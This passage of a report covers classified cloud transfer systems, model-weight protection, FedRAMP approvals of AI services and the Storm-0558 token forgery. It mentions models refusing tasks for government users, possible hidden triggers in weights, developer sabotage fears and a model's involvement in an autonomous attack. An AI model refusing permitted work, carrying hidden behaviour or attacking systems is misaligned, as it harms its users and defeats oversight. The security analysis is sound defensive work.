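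The simplest type of cross-domain solution is a one-way link, or diode. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes a common design, a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so hackers can't reverse the flow by changing the software. The receiver also can't report a missing piece of a file, so the sender may have to send extra data or repeat the transfer.

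A diode doesn't check whether a file is safe. *Into the Breach*, by OPSWAT, which sells such equipment, describes a file's typical route into a classified network. One diode carries the file to an inspection area, where filters examine it and remove forbidden content. A second diode carries only approved files into the classified network.

Some work requires traffic in both directions. A data guard is a computer that connects two or more networks and checks every message against a set of rules before passing it on. Another type of cross domain solution, an access solution, lets someone at a classified computer view a less sensitive network. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements to that network and video images back. The Defense Department presentation *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) says access solutions are the most widely deployed type.

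The usefulness of these outward paths to a thief depends on their capacity and rules. Malicious software that disguised model weights as keystrokes and sent 1,000 characters a second would take more than 60 years to send two terabytes. A guard built to pass short reports should reject such a large file of numbers, but one that allows big files could be much more dangerous.

The large providers offer transfer as a cloud service. With AWS Diode, customers put a file in ordinary cloud storage and the service delivers it to a classified region. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes a security plan and government testing for each transfer workflow. Microsoft's equivalent received an IL6 provisional authorization in May 2023. It moves software from Azure Government to Azure Government Secret through a hardware-enforced one-way link with content filters (Foster, 2023,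 *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret and generally available*).

People can also carry the data by hand on disks. Bachicha, who leads work on these systems at Sandia National Laboratories, includes this "sneakernet" among the methods. DISA moved data this way for years between its IL5 and IL6 software development systems. In June 2025 it announced approval of an AWS transfer system that could replace burning CDs by hand (Mohseni 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*).

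An automated transfer system can record every file and reduces the number of loose disks, but it also becomes a valuable target. Adam lists malicious users and administrators, supply-chain attacks and data theft among the risks. Transfer systems need regular patches and annual reaccreditation. Building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so most customers are better off adapting an approved product.

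### Updates, logs and repairs

Microsoft encourages customers to "build low and deploy high", according to its *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*, as reposted by cellit.in. This means developing software on an unclassified cloud and moving it to the classified one when it's ready, so uncleared engineers can do most of the work.

Suppose Tidewater Archive, the invented company that stores court files, also runs a copy of its service in a Secret region. On Monday its engineers fix a serious flaw, and the unclassified servers install the new version that night. A release team sends the package to the transfer system, which scans it and delivers it on Wednesday. Cleared staff check the signature and install the package on test machines. The installation fails because the installer tries to download a small software library from the internet.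 The library has to go through the same transfer process, so the Secret servers don't receive the fix until the following Tuesday.

A missing library would be a minor nuisance on an ordinary network, but an isolated region needs its own copy of every outside resource its software depends on, such as package libraries, time servers and the services that check digital certificates.

Repairs take longer for a similar reason. In a commercial cloud, the engineer who wrote a program can look at its error records within minutes. In a classified region, those records may contain classified data, so they can't leave the region without review. Cleared staff can describe the problem to the engineer, or a reviewer can approve a cleaned extract for release. The engineer then tries to reproduce the fault on an unclassified copy of the program, which may not work if the fault appears only with the customer's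 data.

The vendor's security team also can't watch the region directly. It may know about a new attack from its work on the commercial cloud, but cleared staff have to carry the warning into the region and search there for signs of the attack.

Slow updates leave known flaws open. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a commercial program to find out what the vendor fixed, then try the flaw on a region that hasn't received the update. They would still need a way in, such as a dishonest user or an infected file. Old filters at the transfer point make it easier to get an infected file through, because they may not recognize recent malware. Slow updates can also cause services to stop working if a certificate expires before its replacement arrives.

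Some security tools reach isolated regions years after their commercial release. AWS launched its Network Firewall service commercially in November 2020 and announced it for the AWS Secret Region in August 2025 (AWS). Customers could have used other firewalls in the meantime, so the region wasn't necessarily unprotected. Outside vendors' products add to the work because each one needs updates. AWS says its software marketplace in the Secret Region opened with 170 products from 30 vendors.

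### How Microsoft put GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud

In May 2024 Microsoft put a service based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that the company spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said that only the US government could reach the network and that about 10,000 people would theoretically have access.

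The model was static, so it could read a user's files but couldn't learn from them. Chappell said this prevented it from absorbing secret information and later revealing it to someone else. A static model can still show a document to the wrong person if the surrounding software gives it access, so the agencies also had to control which files it could retrieve.

The service went live before the intelligence community had tested and accredited it. In January 2025, Azure OpenAI was one of 26 additional products authorized for Azure Government Top Secret under Intelligence Community Directive 503, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). This was almost two years after GPT-4's public release, and the announcement already named a newer model, GPT-4o. DISA authorized the service at IL6 in early February 2025, according to Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for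 all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

Later models arrived much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Microsoft made it available in both classified clouds about five weeks later. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) attributes the faster release to customer demand. The existing approvals and hardware probably helped too. Delays remain, however. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as a recent addition to the classified clouds. In September, Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog announced three GPT-5.6 models for the unclassified government cloud.

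### Who controls the model once it is inside

Public accounts of the GPT-4 deployment don't explain how the model's weights entered the isolated region. Transferring a two-terabyte model is itself easy. A one-way link at ten gigabits per second could carry the weights in under half an hour, or a courier could bring them on an encrypted drive.

Checking the weights is harder. Staff can compare a digital fingerprint of the file before and after the transfer to confirm that nobody changed it on the way. They can also reject file formats that allow hidden program code. But content filters can't detect from billions of numbers whether somebody trained the model to behave badly in rare situations. Staff have to test the model's behavior, and even careful tests can miss a rare trigger.

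Once the weights are inside the region, the 10,000 potential users don't need access to the file, because they send prompts to a service and receive answers. The people who could copy the weights are mainly those who administer the storage, the encryption keys and the machines that run the model. Someone who can change the approved file could also replace it with an altered model.

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune models with their own data, and Azure Machine Learning lets them train open models or bring in their own. A model fine-tuned on Top Secret reports may reproduce parts of them, so the agency has to protect the new weights as classified data, even if the original weights were unclassified when they entered the data center.

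Confidential computing can reduce how much the administrators see. It runs a program in a protected area of the processor, which keeps the memory encrypted and shields it from more privileged software. The customer can withhold a decryption key until it has checked that the machine has this protection. Microsoft made such machines available at every US classification level in March 2026 (*Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines*, 2026). These machines use AMD processors, but a large model runs mostly on separate AI chips. Protecting its weights would require extending the encrypted area to those chips and to the connections between them.

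The developer can see little of how people use the model. Microsoft says that prompts and answers in its Top Secret cloud are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic made similar statements in court in 2026, after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, declared that the company lacked the access needed to disable Claude during military operations, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In a later filing, Anthropic argued that it couldn't manipulate Claude on classified military networks, Newsday reports. Anthropic also said in the filing that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

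Anthropic had an interest in showing that it couldn't interfere, but its description is consistent with how Microsoft says its own isolated service works. A developer can still influence such a model by training it beforehand and through each new version the customer accepts. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

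A developer that can't see an isolated region's logs can't detect someone copying its model weights there. It has to rely on the cloud provider and the agency to notice the theft and tell the developer.

### Amazon, Google, Oracle and newcomers

Amazon has operated classified cloud regions the longest. It opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 under an intelligence contract reportedly worth $600 million. The region essentially reproduced AWS's public cloud in a secured facility exclusively for the intelligence community, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). AWS added a Secret region in 2017 and has since opened a second region at each level. The Secret cloud is approved under IL6 and Intelligence Community Directive 503 (AWS).

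More organizations are gaining access to these regions. *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 AWS opened Secret-West to cleared defense contractors that build and test systems for national security work. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) adds that AWS offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. Contractors can now develop software closer to where the government will use it, but there are also more people and companies whose mistakes could affect the region.

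In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, announced an AWS-based cloud for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category that includes nuclear weapon designs. The agency calls the system the first cloud environment with an enterprise authorization for such data and plans to use it for AI research (NNSA, 2026).

Google sells an air-gapped cloud, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, as equipment that a customer can install in its own building. It doesn't need a connection to Google or the internet, and the customer can choose who operates it. Google also offers its Gemini models on this equipment. Compared with a region in the provider's own data center, this gives the customer more control over the building and the model's developer less control over where its weights are. Oracle, like Amazon and Microsoft, operates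 separate regions for classified US work. It also sells isolated regions to other governments.

In a newer arrangement, an AI cloud company partners with a separate firm that knows how to do classified work. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans to run its cloud in SCIF-accredited data centers with the defense contractor Leidos, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

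The companies have announced far more computing power for these clouds than the early regions had.

| Provider | Announcement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion and nearly 1.3 gigawatts, with construction starting in 2026 | Top Secret, Secret and unclassified GovCloud regions |
| Amazon and Nvidia | 100,000 AI chips, announced in August 2026 | Government work at IL6 and above |
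| Microsoft | Nvidia H200 chips, announced in December 2025 | Secret and Top Secret clouds |

The 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon describes as new AI and supercomputing capacity includes GovCloud, so the classified share may be much smaller. The 100,000 chips are also only planned (Amazon). They equal 5% of the 2 million that AWS intends to add worldwide in 2027 and 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). Amazon also offers government customers Trainium, an AI chip it designs itself.

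The AI chips come from the commercial supply chain. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and relies heavily on factories in Taiwan to make them. Other companies assemble the chips into servers before they reach the classified building. Inspectors can check serial numbers, software and visible parts, but a change inside a chip would be much harder to find.

### What an air gap does for model weights

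An air gap stops a foreign hacker from attacking directly from the internet, which is the easiest way in. It also makes theft harder to complete, because a hacker who gets malicious software inside still has to send it instructions and get a large file out. An air-gapped region therefore protects against criminals and most ordinary hackers much better than a government region with internet access does.

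Two past breaches show that a classified network can fail without a direct internet connection. In 2008, malware from an infected flash drive spread through both unclassified and classified US military systems. In 2009 and 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with legitimate access, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, partly onto rewritable CDs. Neither case involved an isolated AI cloud, and the military has since tightened its rules on removable media.

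Two terabytes of model weights fit on a small portable drive, so an air gap alone would not stop a dishonest administrator from carrying them out. The controls that matter most against this are inside the building. In addition to the air gap, the region could require two people to approve any access to the weights, block unapproved drives, keep decryption keys in protected hardware and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model.

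A Secret region is isolated from the internet, but classified networks may still connect it to users' computers at many bases and companies. Intruders who take over one of those computers can attack the region as an insider would. A small air-gapped laboratory with 50 users could therefore be easier to defend than a national cloud with thousands.

Putting a copy of the weights in a classified region also doesn't protect the original. If a developer sells the same model through its commercial service, a thief can attack that service instead. A developer that put its weights in all four of AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions would add at least four copies to protect. Each region has its own staff, hardware and transfer points, and foreign intelligence services already want the other secrets stored there. The total chance of theft can rise even if every new copy is better protected than the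 original.

The air gap helps most when the isolated copy is the only one. Before release, for example, a developer might keep a new model in one disconnected facility and let a small team test it there. After release, the developer would have to decide whether serving classified customers is worth the extra copies.

### Whether frontier training could happen inside

These clouds can support training on a modest scale. Microsoft's H200 clusters can grow to thousands of chips, according to its *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025), and the company advertises faster training as one use. For comparison, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 slightly older Nvidia chips in 2024. Amazon's planned 100,000 chips could support much larger projects if enough of them were in one tightly connected cluster, but agencies may prefer to spread them over several sites and use them mostly to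 answer analysts' questions.

Bringing in the training data would not be the main obstacle. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At four bytes each, they would take up 60 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second one-way link could carry in about 13 hours. Images and video would take longer to transfer, but they could be brought in on drives.

Staffing would be harder. Researchers adjust code, investigate strange results and run many smaller experiments before and during a large training run. Meta also reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. The citizenship and clearance rules at IL6 would exclude many employees of a frontier developer, and the researchers who qualified would have to work without live access to outside websites and software libraries.

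The rules on who may use a Secret cloud would probably also exclude a company training a model for the general public, but a government project to train a model for its own use would fit those rules much better.

A commercial model would also have to leave the isolated region. Officials would first need to decide whether its weights, a file of a trillion numbers, contained any classified information, which might have got in if somebody mixed the wrong documents into the training data. No reviewer could determine this by reading the weights. The transfer system would also have to let a huge file out, which it should prevent when the file is somebody else's model.

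A private developer could instead run its own data center with parts of this design, such as one-way links, separate login keys and tightly controlled staff. It could train models there without following the rules for classified data. But to sell a model's answers to the public, it would need either an outgoing connection from the data center or another copy of the weights elsewhere.

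## How AI services obtained these authorizations

AI services have obtained government cloud approvals in three ways. AWS added models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 to a service that already had an approval. OpenAI took its own product, ChatGPT Enterprise, through FedRAMP. Anthropic put its Claude application on a platform run by the software company Palantir, which has its own approvals. In each case, reviewers examined a cloud service that handles government data. Anthropic tells government customers that FedRAMP and the impact levels certify cloud services, and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services".

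### Adding a model to an approved cloud

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, had FedRAMP High authorization in one GovCloud region by August 1, 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024). That authorization didn't cover every model in the service, and the first Claude and Llama models received FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals in May 2025. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* describes AWS as the first cloud provider to obtain those approvals for the two model families.

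Features need approval too. The May 2025 AWS announcement also covered Bedrock's tools for building agents, searching a customer's documents, filtering answers and evaluating models. A feature can have a lower approval level than the service it belongs to. AWS's list of military approvals includes Bedrock up to IL6, but AgentCore, a newer set of tools for running AI agents, only up to IL5.

In June 2026 AWS announced FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for GPT-5.4, two sizes of GPT OSS and four of Nvidia's Nemotron models (AWS (2026)). Anyone can download the GPT OSS weights, but OpenAI has not published those of GPT-5.4. AWS now holds and runs unpublished OpenAI weights in a government region, as it already did with Anthropic's.

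The authorization boundary in this arrangement is AWS's and includes the machines that store and run the weights, along with the serving software that passes prompts to the model and returns its answers. The developer's offices, code and training systems are outside the boundary because they aren't part of Bedrock and don't receive government prompts. A thief could therefore copy Claude's weights from Anthropic's own computers without touching any system that Bedrock's assessor examined.

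A customer that builds on Bedrock inherits much of AWS's compliance. If the vendor of the invented Defense Relocation Office's chatbot had used Claude in GovCloud, it could have relied on AWS to control access to the data centers, vet AWS's staff and maintain the servers. The vendor would still have had to show that the chatbot kept each family's file from other families, and the office would still have needed its own ATO.

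Google and Microsoft have used the same approach. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) listed Claude at FedRAMP High and IL2 in Vertex AI, Google's model service. Some Claude models had already reached IL5 in Bedrock by then, so a model's highest approval depends on which cloud it runs in. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, so the reviewers of that service assessed Microsoft's cloud, not OpenAI's.

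### How a single model gets its status

AWS publishes two lists of Bedrock models for GovCloud customers. One shows which models are available in each region, and the other shows which have FedRAMP and Defense Department approval. In late June 2026, AWS described GPT-5.4 as authorized but Claude Opus 4.8 only as "available". A customer could apparently have turned on Opus 4.8 in a region approved at FedRAMP High before the model itself had that approval.

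A May 2026 copy of AWS's approval list, *Amazon Bedrock models*, included nine Claude models. It had separate columns for FedRAMP Moderate in AWS's commercial regions and FedRAMP High in GovCloud. The Claude models had 13 of the 18 possible marks, so some were approved in one environment but not the other.

AWS describes models as approved, while Anthropic says FedRAMP doesn't certify models. These statements can both be right, because a model has approved status only as it runs in a particular service and region, and the same weights on an ordinary server don't have it.

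Adding a model is a change to a certified service, and under FedRAMP's change rules AWS apparently decides how significant that change is. AWS directs customers to its change notices for news about its certifications. A new model that runs on the same machines with the same serving software alters little that the SP 800-53 controls cover, so it is reasonable for AWS to do much of the assessment itself. But a mark on AWS's list doesn't show what AWS or its assessor tested, and an agency that wants to know has to ask for the evidence.

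### What AWS means by "zero operator access"

AWS advertises that no operator, whether at AWS or at the model's developer, can access prompts, answers or model weights on Bedrock "during inference", meaning while the model is producing answers. In another post, AWS says it designed Mantle, the software that runs the models, so that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data.

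The design relies partly on attestation, in which a machine produces a signed record of the software it has started. If someone replaces the software with a version that copies prompts or weights, the result no longer matches the approved record.

A promise of zero operator access goes further than the approvals require. DISA's IL5 rules let employees with the required background investigations work on customer data, so a provider could hold an IL5 approval without anything like zero operator access. The promise may therefore give someone worried about a dishonest administrator more assurance than the approval does.

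This protection doesn't cover every stage of handling the weights. Before inference begins, AWS has to receive them from the developer, store them and load them onto machines. AWS engineers also write the software that attestation treats as genuine. A thief who reached the stored copy, or slipped a change into an approved version of the software, could get around the protection. This description comes from AWS, and a Class D (formerly High) label doesn't show whether an assessor tried to defeat the protection.

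When AWS announced the June 2026 approvals, it mentioned zero operator access only for the OpenAI and Nvidia models. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* now says every Bedrock model runs on Mantle, which would extend zero operator access to Claude.

### FedRAMP's priority scheme for AI

A developer that wants to sell its own product directly needs its own certification. In August 2025, FedRAMP made this faster for a few AI companies. According to GSA, the Chief Information Officers Council, which represents agencies' technology heads, urgently asked the FedRAMP Board in an August 12 letter to prioritize AI assistants for routine use by federal workers. The faster process took effect on August 18.

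FedRAMP (2025) required a service to meet all of these conditions:

- It has business features such as single sign-on, automatic account management, role-based access and usage analytics.
- It keeps customers' data separate and protected, and nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the largest agencies want it, or the council specifically recommends it.
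- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide purchasing program.
- It can meet the requirements of 20x within two months of being accepted.

Only the condition on data concerns the contents of a model, and it protects information the model has learned from the customer's data. None of the conditions covers how the developer protects its own weights from theft, so priority status is not evidence of good weight security. The omission is unsurprising because the scheme is meant to get chatbots to federal employees quickly.

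ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. A source told FedScoop that OpenAI had received priority (*ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*). OpenAI planned to finish a 20x authorization at the Low tier by early November 2025, but the FedRAMP Marketplace dates the service's certification to January 9, 2026, about two months later. The January date is probably that of an earlier approval at Low, because the entry now shows Class C (formerly Moderate) and OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization only on April 27.

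GSA warned when it announced the scheme that FedRAMP's focus on quick authorizations would affect the timelines of its other projects.

### Certifying the developer's own product

OpenAI's certification covers ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets customers' software send requests to OpenAI's models. The government version offers less than the commercial one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies' software must use a separate government address, and models for images, speech and life science are not yet available. Web searches use pages that OpenAI has already stored, so the results may be out of date.

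Agencies' prompts pass through the machines that run the GPT models, so those machines, the serving software and the copies of the weights on them should all be inside the boundary under FedRAMP 20x. OpenAI's training systems are probably outside, since OpenAI says it doesn't train on these customers' data. They arguably belong inside, because someone who tampered with a model during training might cause it to leak or corrupt an agency's data later. Agencies can check the scope in the material that OpenAI (2026) offers through its Trust Portal.

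OpenAI presumably inherits the security of the buildings and basic infrastructure from a certified cloud, as the early phases of 20x required.

It is easier to add new models to this service than to AWS's approval list. OpenAI makes all the flagship GPT models in its commercial API available in the government version, and it uses FedRAMP's change notices to add features. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. The certification did not prevent OpenAI from adding them, because FedRAMP had reviewed how OpenAI protects agencies' data, not what its models might do to other people's systems.

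Other developers have used 20x. Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot certification in Class B (formerly Low). Perplexity's full Class C certification covers its Enterprise product and API Platform, and Will reports that the certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use them. Perplexity's service searches the live web, which ChatGPT's government version didn't offer, so the same class can cover products with quite different connections to the internet.

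Anthropic's FedRAMP Marketplace entry shows a 20x application at the "Initial Implementation" stage, with no certification, agency authorizations or class yet.

### Running on another company's platform

Palantir announced in April 2025 that Anthropic would offer its Claude application to agencies through FedStart, a service that lets other companies run their products inside Palantir's approved environment. This made the application available at FedRAMP High and IL5 without Anthropic getting its own certification. FedScoop reported at the time that Anthropic had also shown interest in getting one.

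Google Cloud hosts the system and protects the buildings and machines, Palantir runs the approved platform, and Anthropic supplies the application. The main reviews covered Google's infrastructure and Palantir's platform. Anthropic inherits safeguards from both but remains responsible for flaws in its own code.

The weights may not be on Palantir's platform. An application there can send its prompts to a model that runs elsewhere, for example in Vertex AI. The weights and the software that serves them would then be inside Google's boundary, and Palantir's approval would not cover them. Anthropic's training systems are outside both companies' boundaries.

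This arrangement probably also explains why Anthropic describes Claude for Government, its application for federal customers, as authorized at FedRAMP High, although its own Marketplace entry shows no certification. The High status most likely comes from Palantir's platform. Even so, Anthropic says customers with export-controlled military data can use Claude for that data only on Bedrock.

Smaller companies use similar platforms. The security company Dropzone AI, for example, is listed under Game Warden, a platform run by Second Front Systems. The FedRAMP Marketplace shows a Class D certification for Game Warden dated August 12, 2025, with four agency authorizations. Game Warden already had listings at IL2, IL4 and IL5, according to Intelligence Community News' *Game Warden available on Google Cloud for FedRAMP High*.

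On military networks, applications on Game Warden inherit the platform's ATO, and each can receive a "Certificate to Field" for use on NIPRNet (AWS). AWS Marketplace's *Game Warden* lists a price of $500,000 a year plus $50,000 for installation, and advertises an ATO in as little as 90 days. The price is much lower than the $3 million a small business told GAO it had spent on its own authorization, but the annual fee recurs and excludes some AWS charges.

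Under this arrangement, a buyer can mistake the platform's authorization for an assessment of the application. Suppose Tidewater Archive, the invented company that stores court files, moved its software to an approved platform. The platform's patched servers and vetted staff would help, but they would not stop a flaw in Tidewater's software from letting one court open another's sealed files. An agency should ask which controls the vendor inherits from the platform and who tested the rest.

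### Where AI offerings stood in late 2026

The FedRAMP Marketplace lists cloud services, so customers can use it to check the status of ChatGPT or Game Warden. To check the status of a single model inside Bedrock or Vertex AI, they depend on what the cloud provider or developer publishes.

| Offering | Tier | How it got there | Date | Status according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Bedrock, GovCloud | Class D, IL4, IL5, for approved models | Added to an approved cloud | Since May 2025 | AWS |
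| GPT-5.4, GPT OSS and Nemotron in Bedrock, GovCloud | Class D, IL4, IL5 | Added to an approved cloud | June 2026 | AWS |
| Claude in Bedrock, AWS Secret Region | IL6 | Added to an approved cloud | Available in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude in Vertex AI | Class D, IL2 | Added to an approved cloud | By June 2025 | Anthropic |
| Azure OpenAI | IL6 and Top Secret | Microsoft's own cloud service | Early 2025 | Microsoft |
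| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, 20x pilot | Developer's own certification | January 2026; Moderate announced in April | FedRAMP Marketplace |
| Gemini for Government | Class B, 20x pilot | Developer's own certification | Listed in November 2026 | Will, linking to the Marketplace |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, full 20x | Developer's own certification | November 2026 | Will, linking to the Marketplace |
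| Anthropic's own 20x application | None yet | Developer's own certification | In process in November 2026 | FedRAMP Marketplace |
| Claude for Government | Class D | Probably Palantir's platform | Announced in April 2025 | Anthropic |
| Game Warden, which hosts other companies' applications | Class D, IL5 | Platform's own certification | August 2025 for FedRAMP | FedRAMP Marketplace |

Every Class D entry is based on Rev5 because 20x doesn't yet cover that class. Developers that want the highest FedRAMP tier quickly still have to go through another company's cloud or platform.

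### Why the Pentagon excluded an approved supplier

By early 2026 Anthropic had passed several government reviews. Military users could run Claude in Bedrock at IL5. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department had also been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025.

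The dispute began when the department told Anthropic in fall 2025 to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

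The department based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. Anthropic argued that the designation was retaliation for its public views on AI safety. It also said its restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, and that it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude.

On August 27, 2026, the district court in California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk violated the First Amendment and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of one. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once they were in a national security system. It also found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

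On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

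The California court put most emphasis on what Anthropic could do after delivering a model, while the appeals court put more on what the company had trained into it beforehand. An IL5 approval is somewhat relevant to access after delivery because it limits who can reach the running service, but it doesn't cover training, which takes place outside the authorization boundary. The Defense Department also feared that the developer had too much influence over the model, whereas a developer guarding its weights fears that someone else will copy them.

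On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

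AWS has kept offering Claude in GovCloud and added Opus 4.8 more than three months after the designation. A military buyer could therefore find Claude models on AWS's list of approved models and still be barred from using them.

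## The Storm-0558 breach of Microsoft's authorized cloud

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the mail of senior US officials in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They used a signing key that belonged to Microsoft to forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security.

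The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Their targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China R. Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. They kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing that June.

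### How one key opened so many mailboxes

After a user logs in, the identity system gives the browser a signed token. The browser presents the token to the email service, which opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. The identity system signs tokens with a private key that it keeps secret. Other services check the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

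Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this kind of system "stateless". The email service relies on the token's contents and doesn't check with the identity system to confirm that it issued the token. This works well for millions of users, but a token signed with a stolen private key looks just like a genuine one.

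Many familiar safeguards don't help against a forged token. The thief doesn't need the user's password or phone, because the email service takes the token as proof that the user has already passed those checks. Encrypting the stored mail doesn't help either, since the service decrypts a mailbox for anyone whose token it accepts.

Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for enterprise accounts. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system, so it should have given access only to personal mail. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The enterprise system replaced its keys automatically, but employees replaced the consumer keys by hand. After a major 2021 outage connected with that manual work, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for old keys that were still valid.

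Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a consumer key was able to work on enterprise mail. In September 2018, the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise public keys in a single list for applications that served both kinds of customer. An application using that list had to verify the signature and confirm that the key was the right type for the account. Microsoft's software library checked only the signature, but the email developers assumed it did both when they switched to the common list in 2022.

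| What the email service needed to know | A token forged for a State Department mailbox | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Did a genuine Microsoft key sign it? | Yes, the stolen 2016 key | It passed |
| Is the key still valid? | Yes, although Microsoft had meant to retire it in 2021 | It passed |
| Is the key meant for enterprise accounts? | No, for consumer accounts | Nothing checked |
| Did Microsoft's identity system issue this token? | No | Nothing checked |

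With the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. It could also have forged tokens for other applications that accepted consumer accounts or made the same mistake in checking keys. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only for email. It believed the group had limited its targets to avoid detection, so the small number of victims reflects the group's choices more than Microsoft's defenses.

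### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team saw unusual activity in its mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day it received several alerts from a rule it had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, for programs behaving unusually. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and told Microsoft the same day.

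Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium plan. State had bought one, the G5 license for government agencies, but few if any of the other victims had. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, later recreated most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. Most victims therefore lacked the best evidence of the intrusion. But buying the log would not have been enough by itself. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to.

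Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that the hackers were signing their own tokens with a consumer key. After Microsoft revoked the key, it saw the group turn almost immediately to phishing, a sign that the forged tokens no longer worked.

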